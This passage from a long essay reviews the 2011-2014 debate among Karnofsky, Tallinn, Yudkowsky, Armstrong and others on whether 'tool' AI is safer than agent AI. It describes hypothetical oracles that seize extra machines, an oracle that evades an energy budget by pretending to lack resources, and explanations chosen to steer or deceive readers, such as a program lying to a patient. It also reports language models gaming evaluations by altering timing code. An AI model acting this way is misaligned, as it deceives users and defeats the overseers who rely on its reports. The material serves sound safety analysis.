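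Tallinn's dilemma therefore shows that a tool's safety can't depend on its being bad at some things, because the people who want an AGI want it to be good at all of them, but it doesn't show that a powerful tool must in fact be an agent. By late June Tallinn agreed that Karnofsky's system was possible, "just like an asteroid strike is", and the argument moved on to how likely it was to be built first and remain a tool.

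They never settled that question. Karnofsky thought their remaining differences were more about philosophy and guesses about how people would behave than about computer science. Tallinn saw little value in further analysis, since they had found a concrete disagreement about probability. Each thought the other's scenario required too many things to go a particular way. Karnofsky added that he didn't consider an AGI of any kind the most likely outcome. He expected narrow AI to make the institute's work irrelevant first, and he saw a strong possibility that their whole framework was wrong and that the conversation would "seem silly in 50 years".

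### Objection 2

Karnofsky made the argument public in May 2012 as the second of three main objections to the institute's case. His first objection explains why he cared so much about an alternative to agents. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent even if the institute built an AGI it believed to be Friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the reasoning. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" wrongly. His own reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He admitted he had no tight argument for the 90 percent figure.

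In his second objection, Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that differ only in their second step. Both first calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky argued that the tool's instructions, separately or together, do not direct it to maximise anything, and he called it "a category error" to say that such a program "wants" something. It may misread the request and rank the wrong option first, as a route planner may pick the wrong one of two towns with the same name, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

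This works as long as the second step is a fixed routine for displaying results. If the program also searches for the best way to explain its plan, that search needs its own measure of success. Yudkowsky soon based an objection on this point, as did Armstrong in *Tools versus agents*.

Karnofsky thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default, since practically all existing software can run as one. Even Watson, the IBM system that had competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its top candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one. He also suggested, less confidently, that intelligence inherently involves considering and scoring possible actions before taking any.

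He also challenged the institute to describe a route to AGI that lets programmers deliberately design the utility function but doesn't let them replace the instruction "execute" with "communicate". Programmers who copied and enhanced a human brain without understanding it, for example, might be unable to do either. This is a clever argument against people who planned to write a utility function by hand, because their plan already assumed that they could separate the system's parts. It has much less force against anyone who expects AGI to come from training, because programmers don't write a utility function that way.

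One of three replies Karnofsky had heard was that AGI would come from a program that rewrites itself, and that the result would inevitably be an agent. He answered that a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, and then stop and produce a new tool. He also believed that any software able to do this would probably already be useful as a powerful tool. But limiting the number of rounds doesn't limit what changes in each one, so his answer doesn't settle the question Yudkowsky raised in 2008, whether a system that has modified itself many times would still only answer questions.

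Others said that a tool would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as fixed, except perhaps for a few simple, safe actions that its programmers have approved in advance, such as querying Google. If more data would help, it can print what it suggests collecting and why. He allowed that people might gradually let it skip some of these reviews once experience in a particular domain showed that its suggestions worked as intended. By his own account, a tool might therefore gain some of an agent's independence in tested steps, which he thought much safer than launching a finished agent based on a theory.

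The remaining reply concerned the race for power. Karnofsky added to his point about reckless programmers that Friendliness theory would slow them down in much the same way as the ordinary caution they had already rejected.

Karnofsky was most bothered that the literature seemed to assume its conclusion. People had often referred him to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro for the argument that an AGI would develop certain goals, but Omohundro had defined artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Muehlhauser had used a similar definition in his taxonomy that March. Such a definition can't show that a capable system without goals is impossible, or even unlikely.

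### No recommendation

GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the institute, though Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments. Besides making the argument about tool AI, he complained of the institute's weak public reasoning, its few impressive endorsements and a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about the cause to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend gifts to charities later. He thought withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating would.

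Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed. He commented that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put tool AI in the second group. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour and promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies. It is hard to blame Karnofsky for failing to find the institute's answer, since Muehlhauser, its director, said it had not yet written a clear one.

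### Was the idea obvious?

Yudkowsky replied on 12 June 2012 with four points. He argued that building a planning oracle would take much the same work as building an agent, and that the oracle's search and explanations could go wrong in ways that aren't apparent from a description of it in English. His other two points concerned the Singularity Institute's conduct.

Yudkowsky denied that tool AI was so obvious a solution that the Singularity Institute had been negligent in not discussing it. He pointed out that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had not proposed it, and that the leading textbook gave three and a half pages to the risks of AI without mentioning it. Other people had different solutions that they considered obvious. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with machines, and Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that valued a certain kind of complexity. Yudkowsky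 asked for some compassion for people who couldn't answer everyone.

He also disputed that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their fuel mix without the driver's, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overlook such software because it runs without their input. These examples refute the claim that software usually advises people, but not Karnofsky's weaker claim that it could. Nobody would buy a car that displayed its recommended fuel mix and waited for approval, but an engineer could build one.

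The claim that the idea wasn't obvious is in tension with Yudkowsky's own 2008 essay, which answered a suggestion he had often heard, that the AI should only answer questions. Yudkowsky maintained that a tool is just a kind of oracle, which would mean the institute had known about the idea for years. Karnofsky maintained that it was something new, but in that case the institute could hardly have answered it in advance. One commenter made this last point to Karnofsky, arguing that he was apparently the first person to separate tools from oracles, so it was unreasonable to expect anyone to have anticipated him.

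Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had missed the point. On this reading, Karnofsky was suggesting that the institute investigate tools as a possibly safer design, not asking why it had failed to warn people about them. It could do so just as it investigated Friendly AI, which hardly any AI researchers considered obvious either. The same commenter argued that Google Maps doesn't model its users or try to manipulate them, so Yudkowsky's objections failed for the example he had started from. Someone replied that the debate was about AGI, which Google Maps isn't. Both seem right about the machine they had in mind. Google Maps shows that a planner needn't manipulate anyone, but not that a planner able to do original science would be equally simple inside.

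### Who should judge

Finally, Yudkowsky argued that specialists should choose between designs. Whoever decided to build a planning oracle would need to know how much risk self-modification adds, and what exactly people gain when a human must approve a plan before anything happens. He compared this with Karnofsky's own profession, saying that many people think an institute for evaluating charities is pointless overhead and don't realise what they miss by relying on their instincts. But he admitted that he hadn't made much progress on stating precisely what human approval achieves. Specialists therefore didn't yet have an answer to the question that mattered most to Karnofsky, who claimed that approval achieves a great deal.

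Yudkowsky also challenged the 90 percent estimate. He wrote that human values are complicated but finite, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful experts would all miss something. Karnofsky's point about untested plans is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a specific probability.

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the dispute more precise with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. AIXI considers a vast range of programs that might be generating its observations and uses them to choose the actions that will bring it the most reward. Karnofsky described how a developer might turn a practical approximation of AIXI into a tool. Yudkowsky replied that the programs inside AIXI only have to predict the next piece of sensory data, such as a 1 or a 0. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as a grid of cells, and the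 final prediction could blend many of them. A doctor couldn't just ask what would happen to her patients, because nobody would know which parts of the calculation, if any, represented patients.

Karnofsky agreed that this sounded very difficult in the abstract, but he thought that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome the same problem. Google Maps doesn't think as he does either, yet its users understand its routes. Yudkowsky objected to reasoning from such a simple program. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be considerably harder to find out why it made any given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for doing that. He asked for cases in which the usual approach had failed and developers had needed to prove their software safe before running it. A commenter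 suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code, where a single undetected error can be disastrous.

### Muehlhauser's reply and Karnofsky's summary

In his own reply on 10 July, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute wasn't committed to building a self-improving agent. It wanted a team of experts who could work out which kinds of AI were safe, and those might include tools. He gave Karnofsky credit for not claiming that the world would be fine if people just built tools. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build tools, he argued, a seventh could still build an agent.

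This answer weakened the charge that the institute was promoting the more dangerous design, but it made the institute harder to evaluate. Karnofsky replied that donors can judge a charity with a narrow task by particular results, but must trust the general competence of one that will do whatever reduces the risk from AI. He therefore expected the institute to be more impressive than a charity with a narrower mission. He enjoyed its conferences and Yudkowsky's writing, but didn't find them sufficient to justify that trust.

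On tool AI, Karnofsky concluded that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement. He read two of Yudkowsky's four points as reasons to fund the institute even if tools were the best approach. He still considered tools a distinct and coherent idea, but conceded that he had had limited success formalising it. He also maintained that building tools was probably the faster way to a useful AGI.

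### Karnofsky's later views

Karnofsky met the institute's staff to discuss strategy in 2013, together with Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, and had a similar meeting in 2014, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the grantmaking organisation that grew out of GiveWell. Yudkowsky said in the 2013 meeting that he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook for the first draft, according to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The institute was evidently still working on the clear writing that Muehlhauser had found missing.

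The two sides were also still unsure of each other's views. *conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records a talk they had in January 2014. At the start, Yudkowsky said that he had missed any long public statement Karnofsky had made on the subject, and Muehlhauser said that his last guess about Karnofsky's views had apparently been wrong.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the risks of AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he explained that he had originally guessed that the relevant experts had strong reasons for not worrying and weren't bothering to engage with people who did. He had thought the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate for such a reason. He abandoned his guess about the experts as he got to know AI researchers better, saw how they and others received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,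 and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

These are reasons to stop assuming that the experts had a good answer, but they don't refute the distinction itself. In 2012 Karnofsky had in effect relied on an argument about how software works and a belief that people who knew more would agree with it. He described losing only that belief.

Karnofsky's funding priorities changed substantially. In a post called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that Open Philanthropy would make these risks a major priority in 2016 and called the subject an outstanding opportunity for a funder in its position. Open Philanthropy later funded the institute that he had once advised donors not to support.

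In 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a post on the EA Forum and LessWrong, treated Karnofsky's claim that a tool ought to be the default picture of AGI as a fairly concrete prediction. One commenter read him as arguing only that AI needn't be an agent, and thought the language models of the time supported this. Another thought that developers were heading for exactly the kind of agents the institute had worried about, and that avoiding them would take coordination. The two comments are compatible, because non-agent AI can be possible even if most developers choose to build agents.

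In July of that year Karnofsky gave a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He now thought that AIs might take over even if they were no smarter than humans, whereas he had earlier advised Tallinn to expect something like Google Maps. The interview also covered an idea closer to his 2011 emails, that an AI which did what its users wanted could still be catastrophic.

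## What the search for an answer can do before anything is reported

Karnofsky's program scores every possible action and keeps the best. A computer can do this for three routes to the airport, but a question such as how to cure a disease has far too many possible actions for any computer to score, so the program needs a way to choose which ones to consider. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2012. The choice of which actions to consider affects which answer comes out, and if the system chooses intelligently, the choice may also affect what the system does while it is still working.

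### How the search method affects the answer

Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check all routes. If he were designing it, he would start with A*, a standard method for finding the best path through a network. A* builds partial routes from the starting point. For each one, it adds the minutes driven so far to an estimate of the minutes remaining, and it always extends the route with the lowest total next. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete route to have the lowest total is the fastest possible, even though the program hasn't examined most of the map.

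On a large map this may still be too slow. A variant called weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a number greater than one, which makes the program favour routes that already seem close to the destination. Suppose the weight is 1.5 and there are two partial routes. The motorway has used 4 minutes, with an estimated 36 remaining, and the whole trip will take 40. The coast road has used 30 minutes, with an estimated 12 remaining, but a slow bridge near the end means the whole trip will take 52. Ordinary A* gives them totals of 40 and 42 and continues along the motorway. Weighted A* gives them totals of 4 + 1.5 × 36 = 58 and 30 + 1.5 × 12 = 48, so it continues along the coast road and reports that route. The method guarantees only that its route takes no more than 1.5 times as long as the best one, so here it could take up to 60 minutes.

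Both searches use the same map, destination and scoring rule, so nobody could predict the route from the scoring rule alone. Yudkowsky expected the same of an AGI. At best it would find a good answer, and which one would depend partly on which answers its algorithms could easily generate.

This isn't alarming in itself, since a route that takes 12 minutes longer still reaches the destination, and Karnofsky could have replaced his loop with A* without changing anything else in the program. But it means that a doctor who has carefully checked the scoring rule still doesn't know which of many high-scoring treatments the search will reach first.

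Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. A computer can predict exactly what any sequence of turns will do to a cube, but the puzzle is still hard because there is no perfect measure of how far a position is from the solution. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. That algorithm doesn't always find the shortest solution.

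Yudkowsky argued that Karnofsky's plan to run the human method of prediction on better hardware would therefore not be enough, because no amount of hardware would let people's inborn planning ability find a 20-move solution. To find one, researchers had to study the puzzle's structure and write a program that works quite differently from their own minds. He concluded that a tool that outdid humans at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

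I think this point is stronger than the one about routes, but it doesn't show that the tool would do anything outside the computer.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that researchers solved the cube without altering their own brains. A system could also write and test programs without leaving an enclosed machine. But the tool's first step is no longer a fixed loop that a programmer can read in advance. It is a research project in which the system decides what to try, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one.

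### A hard question and a shortage of machines

Tallinn worried about what such a project might use up. In the 2011 phone call, he gave the example of an oracle that turns the whole planet into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible, to produce or test the answer. A week later, he asked his question about P and NP to test for this danger.

Karnofsky and Tallinn's emails give a second example of a hard question, whether a particular program will ever halt. Running the program for a year without seeing it stop shows only that it doesn't halt within a year, so more computing time always seems useful. Tallinn assumed that an oracle would prefer a future in which it had answered the question, would have powerful subsystems working towards that future, and might know the laws of physics better than its builders.

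Suppose an oracle scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and chooses the option with the highest expected score, which is the probability of answering correctly. It estimates that probability at 60 percent if it uses the hardware it has, 75 percent if it works for another month, and 95 percent if it first acquires more machines, so it acquires the machines. The oracle doesn't need to be ambitious or dislike people to make this choice, and it would make the same choice for any question hard enough for extra machines to help.

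But if the search leaves out the option of acquiring machines, the system will choose to work for another month instead. If the search includes that option but the system can only print its answer, the user gets a recommendation to buy computers. The resource argument therefore depends on whether builders can keep a very capable system from considering such options, or at least from acting on them.

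Builders might instead try to change the scoring. Tallinn thought a safe optimiser and its subsystems would have to be "parameter-sufficing", settling for a good enough result instead of the highest one. This gives limited protection, because a system could reach a target of 70 percent either by working for another month or by acquiring more machines, and the target gives it no reason to prefer the harmless option. Tallinn also wanted to limit the system's interactions with its environment, and he warned that both requirements could be hard to meet.

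A penalty of 0.4 for acquiring machines would lower that option to 0.55, making it worse than answering immediately. But the builder would then have to define "acquiring machines" to include renting them, borrowing them and persuading volunteers to run part of the calculation. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports Bostrom's related concern that an oracle's definition of "resources" could change as it learned more about the world.

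An energy budget enforced from outside avoids this problem, because a circuit breaker doesn't rely on the oracle's definition of anything. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*, one reader doubted that a system would need much energy to become dangerous. Another described how an oracle could get round the limit by answering easy questions, pretending to lack the resources for some hard ones, and later using any spare computing power to work on something unfriendly.

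The person proposing the budget answered that the oracle should also have to supply a record of its calculations. Checkers would demand a random part of the record, which the oracle couldn't predict, and cryptography would make a false record detectable. Failed attempts would leave a record too, as successful ones would. The proposer admitted it was an open question whether people could still spot deception as the tasks became more complex.

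These measures deal fairly well with the simple version of the resource argument. With a fixed budget, the user gets the answer that has a 60 percent chance of being correct. If she wants better odds, she, rather than the system, decides whether to buy more machines.

### Fixed data and fixed actions

Karnofsky answered that both the data and the list of possible actions in his program were fixed. He evidently wasn't worried that his program was unsafe, and he replied only briefly to Tallinn's test, writing that the question "sounds reasonable for one who is worried that their Oracle is unsafe".

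This is a good answer to the example with three options. The actions in Karnofsky's list are things a user might do, and the program never chooses between ways of doing its own calculation.

But this program would never settle whether P equals NP. Suppose each possible proof counts as one action. If proofs are 1,000 symbols long and there are 50 symbols to choose from, the list has 50^1000 entries, or about 10^1699, and the loop will never reach the end of it. A system that could find a proof would have to decide which ideas to explore, how long to spend on each, and when to write a new program to help. Fixing the list of final answers does not limit these intermediate steps.

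A builder could restrict the intermediate steps separately, for example by allowing the system only to read its memory and run programs in an enclosed environment. This restriction would account for most of the search's safety. Karnofsky's program didn't need it because its search was too simple to involve any choices.

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong raised a different problem, about the resources a plan needs when somebody carries it out. He argued that a tool would look for plans that used everything available to its users, including the tool itself. The best-scoring plans might involve creating another AI or releasing the tool from its restrictions. Less drastic plans would also tend to score better if the tool supervised them, which would keep users coming back for more instructions. Armstrong wrote that the AI might have no preferences, "but its plans will have preferences for using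 the AI in future".

This can happen even if the data never change and the program has no goals. The builder could remove the tool from the list of available resources, but someone who wants a cure for a disease would probably want to use the best computer in the building. The user can still reject such a plan, as long as she understands what it involves.

### An oracle that knows only mathematics

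A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a "Math Oracle" that would meet Tallinn's test by knowing almost nothing. Given a set of axioms and a statement, it would try to prove or disprove the statement as quickly as possible. It would know its own source code and could design and run any program inside an idealised virtual computer. After each problem, its operators would restore it to its initial state so that it couldn't accumulate knowledge.

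The commenter suggested a utility of 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of virtual computing cycles before the correct output appears. An oracle that takes 1,000 cycles would score 0.001, and one that takes 500 would score 0.002. The commenter didn't explain why the unit matters, but faster physical machines would shorten the wait without reducing the number of cycles, so the oracle would gain nothing by acquiring them. It also wouldn't know that any such machines existed. The commenter argued that even AIXI, Hutter's ideal reasoner, couldn't work out what the real world is like from so little information, because very different worlds would fit it equally well.

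The proposal answers the resource argument well in principle, but only if the oracle has that little information. A large program's source code may contain a lot of evidence about the people who wrote it. A mathematical system built from a language model wouldn't qualify, because the model would already have been trained on human writing.

Another commenter objected that an oracle restricted to abstract mathematics was "not going to change the world". The commenter thought it would become much more useful if people gave it the laws of physics, and potentially very dangerous if they gave it detailed knowledge about the Earth and humans. The proposer replied that mathematics was immensely useful by itself, and that such an oracle would let people study a superintelligence safely before building a Friendly one. Both could be right, because a mathematical oracle might be very valuable and still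 be unable to help the doctor, whose question is about patients.

In a later version of the idea, an AI system can ask the questions instead of a person. Sarma and colleagues (2017) used the term "domain-specific oracle" for a component that a larger AI system consults about one kind of task, and they treated existing computer algebra systems as primitive examples. Such a component could be safe without making the larger system safe, since the larger system decides what to do with the answers.

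People can also often check mathematical answers with little effort, as Bostrom noted. If an oracle writes its proof in a formal language, a small program can verify each step. This check shows whether the proof is correct, but not what the oracle did to find it. A correct proof would pass even if the oracle had taken over somebody else's computers to find it.

### Bostrom's argument and the evolved circuits

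In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what happens when programmers give software a formal test of success and let it search for a solution that passes, instead of specifying how to do the task. He thought this could go wrong because a sufficiently powerful search might pass the test with a solution nobody intended. As evidence, he cited experiments in which very simple searches had already produced surprising electronic circuits.

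In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) tried to produce a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used only a corner of 100 logic cells on a chip that software could rewire. A clock would have made the task trivial, but he didn't allow one. Each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones changed, and many people thought the task was impossible.

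The search was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of designs, favours the better ones as parents for new designs, and makes random changes. Thompson described each design with 1,800 bits, which allows about 10^542 possibilities. He started with 50 random designs and tested every design on the real chip, scoring it by how differently it responded to the two tones. After about 5,000 generations and roughly 250,000 tests, which took two to three weeks, the search found a circuit that appeared to work perfectly.

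To find the cells that the circuit needed, Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without making the performance worse. Some of the remaining cells had no wired path to the circuit's output. They were apparently affecting their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. A conventional designer would have treated these effects as faults to avoid, but nothing in Thompson's scoring rule discouraged them.

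At first, small measurement effects gave slightly higher scores to useless circuits that connected the input straight to the output, and the search couldn't get past them. Thompson had to recalibrate the scoring so that these circuits got zero.

The other well-known case is closer to what Bostrom feared. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, in this case at 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but Layzell provided only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Since transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

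Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The search had produced radio receivers because these signals stayed steady long enough to do well in a test lasting two thousandths of a second.

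In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure them, because they were using it as an electrical path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

These results show that a search can find unintended solutions without having a goal about the world, or even a model of it. They also show that a builder can be wrong about what is available to a search. Layzell gave his search ten transistors and some switches, but it could also use radio waves, an oscilloscope and a soldering iron.

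Both searches, however, tested each design on physical hardware, where anything in the room could influence the score. Karnofsky's tool would test its actions by predicting their outcomes from stored data, which is more like running a simulation. Bird and Layzell argued that a simulation can't discover a new kind of sensor in the same way, because the experimenter decides in advance how the circuit can interact with its surroundings. A simulated circuit can't pick up radio waves, for example, unless someone has included them in the simulation.

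Simulations can be inaccurate, though. Layzell's successful oscillators didn't oscillate when they were simulated with all the stray capacitance that the physical circuit should have had. A search that relies on an inaccurate predictor can find plans that work only because of the inaccuracy. Karnofsky's fixed data would therefore protect the laboratory from the search, but the search could still give the doctor a treatment that works only in the computer.

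### Planning the search itself

Bostrom's second concern was that software running a sophisticated search would have to manage the search process. Before looking for a solution, it might plan which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It would judge these plans by how likely they were to lead to a solution in the time available. Bostrom suggested that it might find a plan that began with getting more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. He wrote that the software could find such "creative" plans once its cognitive abilities were high enough.

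This is Tallinn's argument with a clearer account of where the options come from. The system generates its own ways of searching, so nobody has to put "acquire more machines" on the list. This is also why a fixed list of final actions doesn't settle whether the system is safe.

Gwern's essay supports part of this account with examples from machine learning. Neural networks can perform better when they choose which parts of an input to focus on, how much computation to use and which data to learn from. Some also choose when to consult an external memory or database. These choices help a system answer questions even if it never carries out a plan for a user.

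But a network that gives more weight to one word than another isn't acquiring anything. The danger arises only when a choice about how to calculate becomes a request to something outside the calculation, such as an instruction to rent a server. An engineer can control this by deciding which requests the machine will pass on. Bostrom's argument shows that a capable search may generate harmful plans for itself, but he needs a further argument to show that those plans could affect anything outside the calculation.

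Grace questioned the earlier assumption that a powerful tool must work by search. A user might tell a tool what she intends to do and ask it to describe the main consequences. The tool would select a description for its accuracy, not its effect on the world, and might produce it through a complicated transformation of the input rather than by comparing alternatives. This is a reasonable objection to treating all intelligence as search, but it applies less to a request to invent a cure, because someone or something has to search for the cure. Whether a strong enough search amounts to having a goal is a separate question.

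Another participant in the same discussion felt safe with ordinary search programs because they were transparent. He could pause a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, and predict exactly what it would do next. He thought only less transparent searches, such as those using neural networks, could generate agents internally. His view is less reassuring now than it was in 2014, because today's most general AI systems are neural networks.

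### Language models that exploit tests

Recent language models provide better evidence than the circuits about whether unintended solutions persist in systems with broad abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that several leading models had exploited flaws in its tests. A model asked to speed up a program might instead alter the code that timed it. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol described the same general problem, and METR did not consider its measurements of that model's abilities robust.

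Unlike Thompson's genetic algorithm, these models can read a description of the task and explain what it is for. Greater understanding evidently doesn't ensure that a system will pursue the intended solution when another one scores better. This supports Bostrom's claim about searches in general and counts against the hope that only crude methods produce unintended solutions.

Tests in which models cheat, for example by tampering with a clock, are much better evidence about the quality of an oracle's answers than about what it might do while working on them, such as seizing resources. The models in these tests can tamper with the clock because they work as agents that can edit files and run programs. A system that can only print an answer can't do that, but it could still print a program that contained the test's expected outputs instead of a way to calculate them, and a tester who looked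 only at the score would accept it.

Many AI products that people use to ask questions can search the web and run code before they reply. Karnofsky's description of a tool with fixed data no longer fits these products, even though their users see only an answer. The safety of their search for an answer depends on what the developer allows the system to do before it replies.

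## How a report can steer the person who reads it

Suppose the search has found a treatment without affecting anything outside its machine. The doctor learns about the treatment only from what the last line of Karnofsky's program displays on her screen. That line is easy to write for a trip to the airport, because a driver can look at a map and recognise the ring road. Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that it would be much harder to write for the kind of answer people want from an AGI.

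One of his examples was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If it recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations, each ending in a position that the program has rated with a formula, which is far too much for anyone to read. In his other example, an oracle reports that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, and people can't confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as the oracle predicts. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold have since become good at predicting how proteins fold, so the doctor could now get a second opinion on that step, but would still be relying on a machine.

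After having to take a dozen answers on faith, the doctor will want plans she can understand, and the builder will be tempted to add "understandable" to the scoring rule. Yudkowsky thought other things would start to go wrong if the builder did so.

### Choosing an explanation

An explanation of a treatment can be ten words long or ten thousand, and it can begin with the benefits or the risks. Many different explanations are true, so a program that composes its own needs a rule for choosing one. Yudkowsky tried to state such a rule precisely. The program models the user and the world, predicts how well the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and picks the explanation with the best match. On this description, the program explains by searching through things it could do to a person, which sounds less harmless than showing somebody a plan.

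The program could also choose the explanation that the reader will approve of later, or the one that leads to the best outcome, and these rules can select different explanations. In an invented example, an operation cures 60 percent of patients but carries some risk, and patients who don't have it usually live with their symptoms for many years. The program can describe the operation in three ways, and it predicts what would happen if it gave each description to 100 patients.

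| What the patient reads | Facts the patient gets right afterwards, out of 10 | Patient's approval a month later, out of 10 | Patients who have the operation | Patients cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cure rate, the risks and the alternatives | 9 | 6 | 50 | 30 |
| Reassurance that either choice is sensible | 5 | 9 | 40 | 24 |
| A false claim that he will die within a year without the operation | 3 | 4 | 95 | 57 |

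A program that maximises accuracy gives the first description, and one that maximises approval gives the second. A program that maximises cures produces the lie, because nearly everyone who believes it has the operation. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a program scored only on how good the end result is may give a false answer whenever acting on that answer leads to a good result. If the score includes the user's happiness, the program scores higher by convincing him to take drugs.

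Even under the accuracy rule, which looks like the safest of the three, the builder has to say which beliefs count. A patient who learns nine true facts about the hospital's history has more accurate beliefs but is no better prepared to decide. A program can also make a person's beliefs more accurate by changing the world to fit them, instead of changing the beliefs.

Viliam_Bur, a commenter on LessWrong, gave an example of this that Yudkowsky used in his reply to Karnofsky. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program picks the cheapest answer among those that will turn out to be correct. A treatment that works would be expensive, so the program instead tells the patient that he will die soon and that nothing can prevent it. He believes this and, in despair, ends his life. His death makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease without anyone paying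 for treatment.

The program in this example selects answers for correctness and low cost. It has no aim of harming the patient, and his death affects its choice only through those two criteria. Another commenter objected that the answer was wrong by the program's own standard, since a program that counts death as getting rid of the disease shouldn't have told the patient that he couldn't get rid of it. Viliam_Bur replied that the builders in his example had asked only for answers that were technically correct and cheap. This seems fair, because a slightly different wording would avoid the contradiction and have the same effect on the patient.

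A more serious objection is that the program can find this answer only if it predicts how the patient will react to each possible message and counts his reaction towards the message's score. One commenter thought that a tool would normally choose an answer separately from choosing how to present it, as Karnofsky's program does, and that somebody would have to program it specially to do anything else. Yudkowsky wanted to show that a rule can sound fine in English and still pick out something terrible when a program applies it literally, and he didn't say that this particular failure was certain.

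### Armstrong on summaries

Armstrong came to a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents*. He expected a superintelligent tool's plans to contain steps like funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or, most probably, typing a long sequence of commands, rather than open proposals to kill everyone. People couldn't tell from such steps where a plan led, so they would have to judge it by the tool's summary. He called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem".

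Armstrong thought a good summary should be reasonably accurate, leave out irrelevant detail and not seduce people into going ahead with the plan. A hypothetical person outside the universe who had watched the whole future unfold should also agree with the summary. This judge is outside the universe so that the plan can't affect them. If the rule were that people in the future must agree that the summary was good, a plan could satisfy it by altering those people. In one of Armstrong's examples, the tool summarises a plan to lobotomise everybody as a plan to cure everybody.

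A builder could try to define a good summary without referring to anyone's reaction. Armstrong replied that the definition would then have to cover everything people care about. If it left out human autonomy, for instance, the best-scoring plans could sacrifice autonomy completely without scoring lower. He thought the definition would take the place of the Friendly utility function that an agent would need, and would be about as hard to write.

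Armstrong also pointed out that builders can't use the tool to find this rule. They might ask it for several summaries of one plan and choose the best, but they could compare the summaries only if they already knew what the plan would do. They could also practise on small problems with known answers. That wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole future of humanity, though he allowed that spot checks would help a little.

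"Nearly the entirety" is too strong for many ordinary requests. Doctors can find out whether a drug helps patients without understanding why it works, and they used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A clinical trial tests the treatment itself, so a misleading summary can't decide the result. Armstrong's argument applies best to plans that people can't try on a small scale first, or whose effects they can't reverse.

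His next argument concerns plans that people would interrupt. He imagined a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the population. An agent could start carrying it out itself. A tool's users would become suspicious after a death or two and stop, so the plan would fail. A tool that predicts this gives the plan a low score. The plans that score well are those that people won't stop, because they never want to or because they find out too late.

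One commenter noted that a tool which takes into account whether people will carry out its plans may produce more reasonable ones, since a plan to kill everybody would never be effective. But the same selection favours plans whose faults take a long time to appear. If one plan poisons a river within a week and another does so after twenty years, the townspeople will stop only the first. Armstrong claims that plans would also tend to bring users back to the tool for more instructions. That would make the problem worse, because users would be relying on the tool to tell them whether anything was going wrong.

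He concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent, and that an oracle was a more sensible compromise.

### Scoring the plan or scoring the reader

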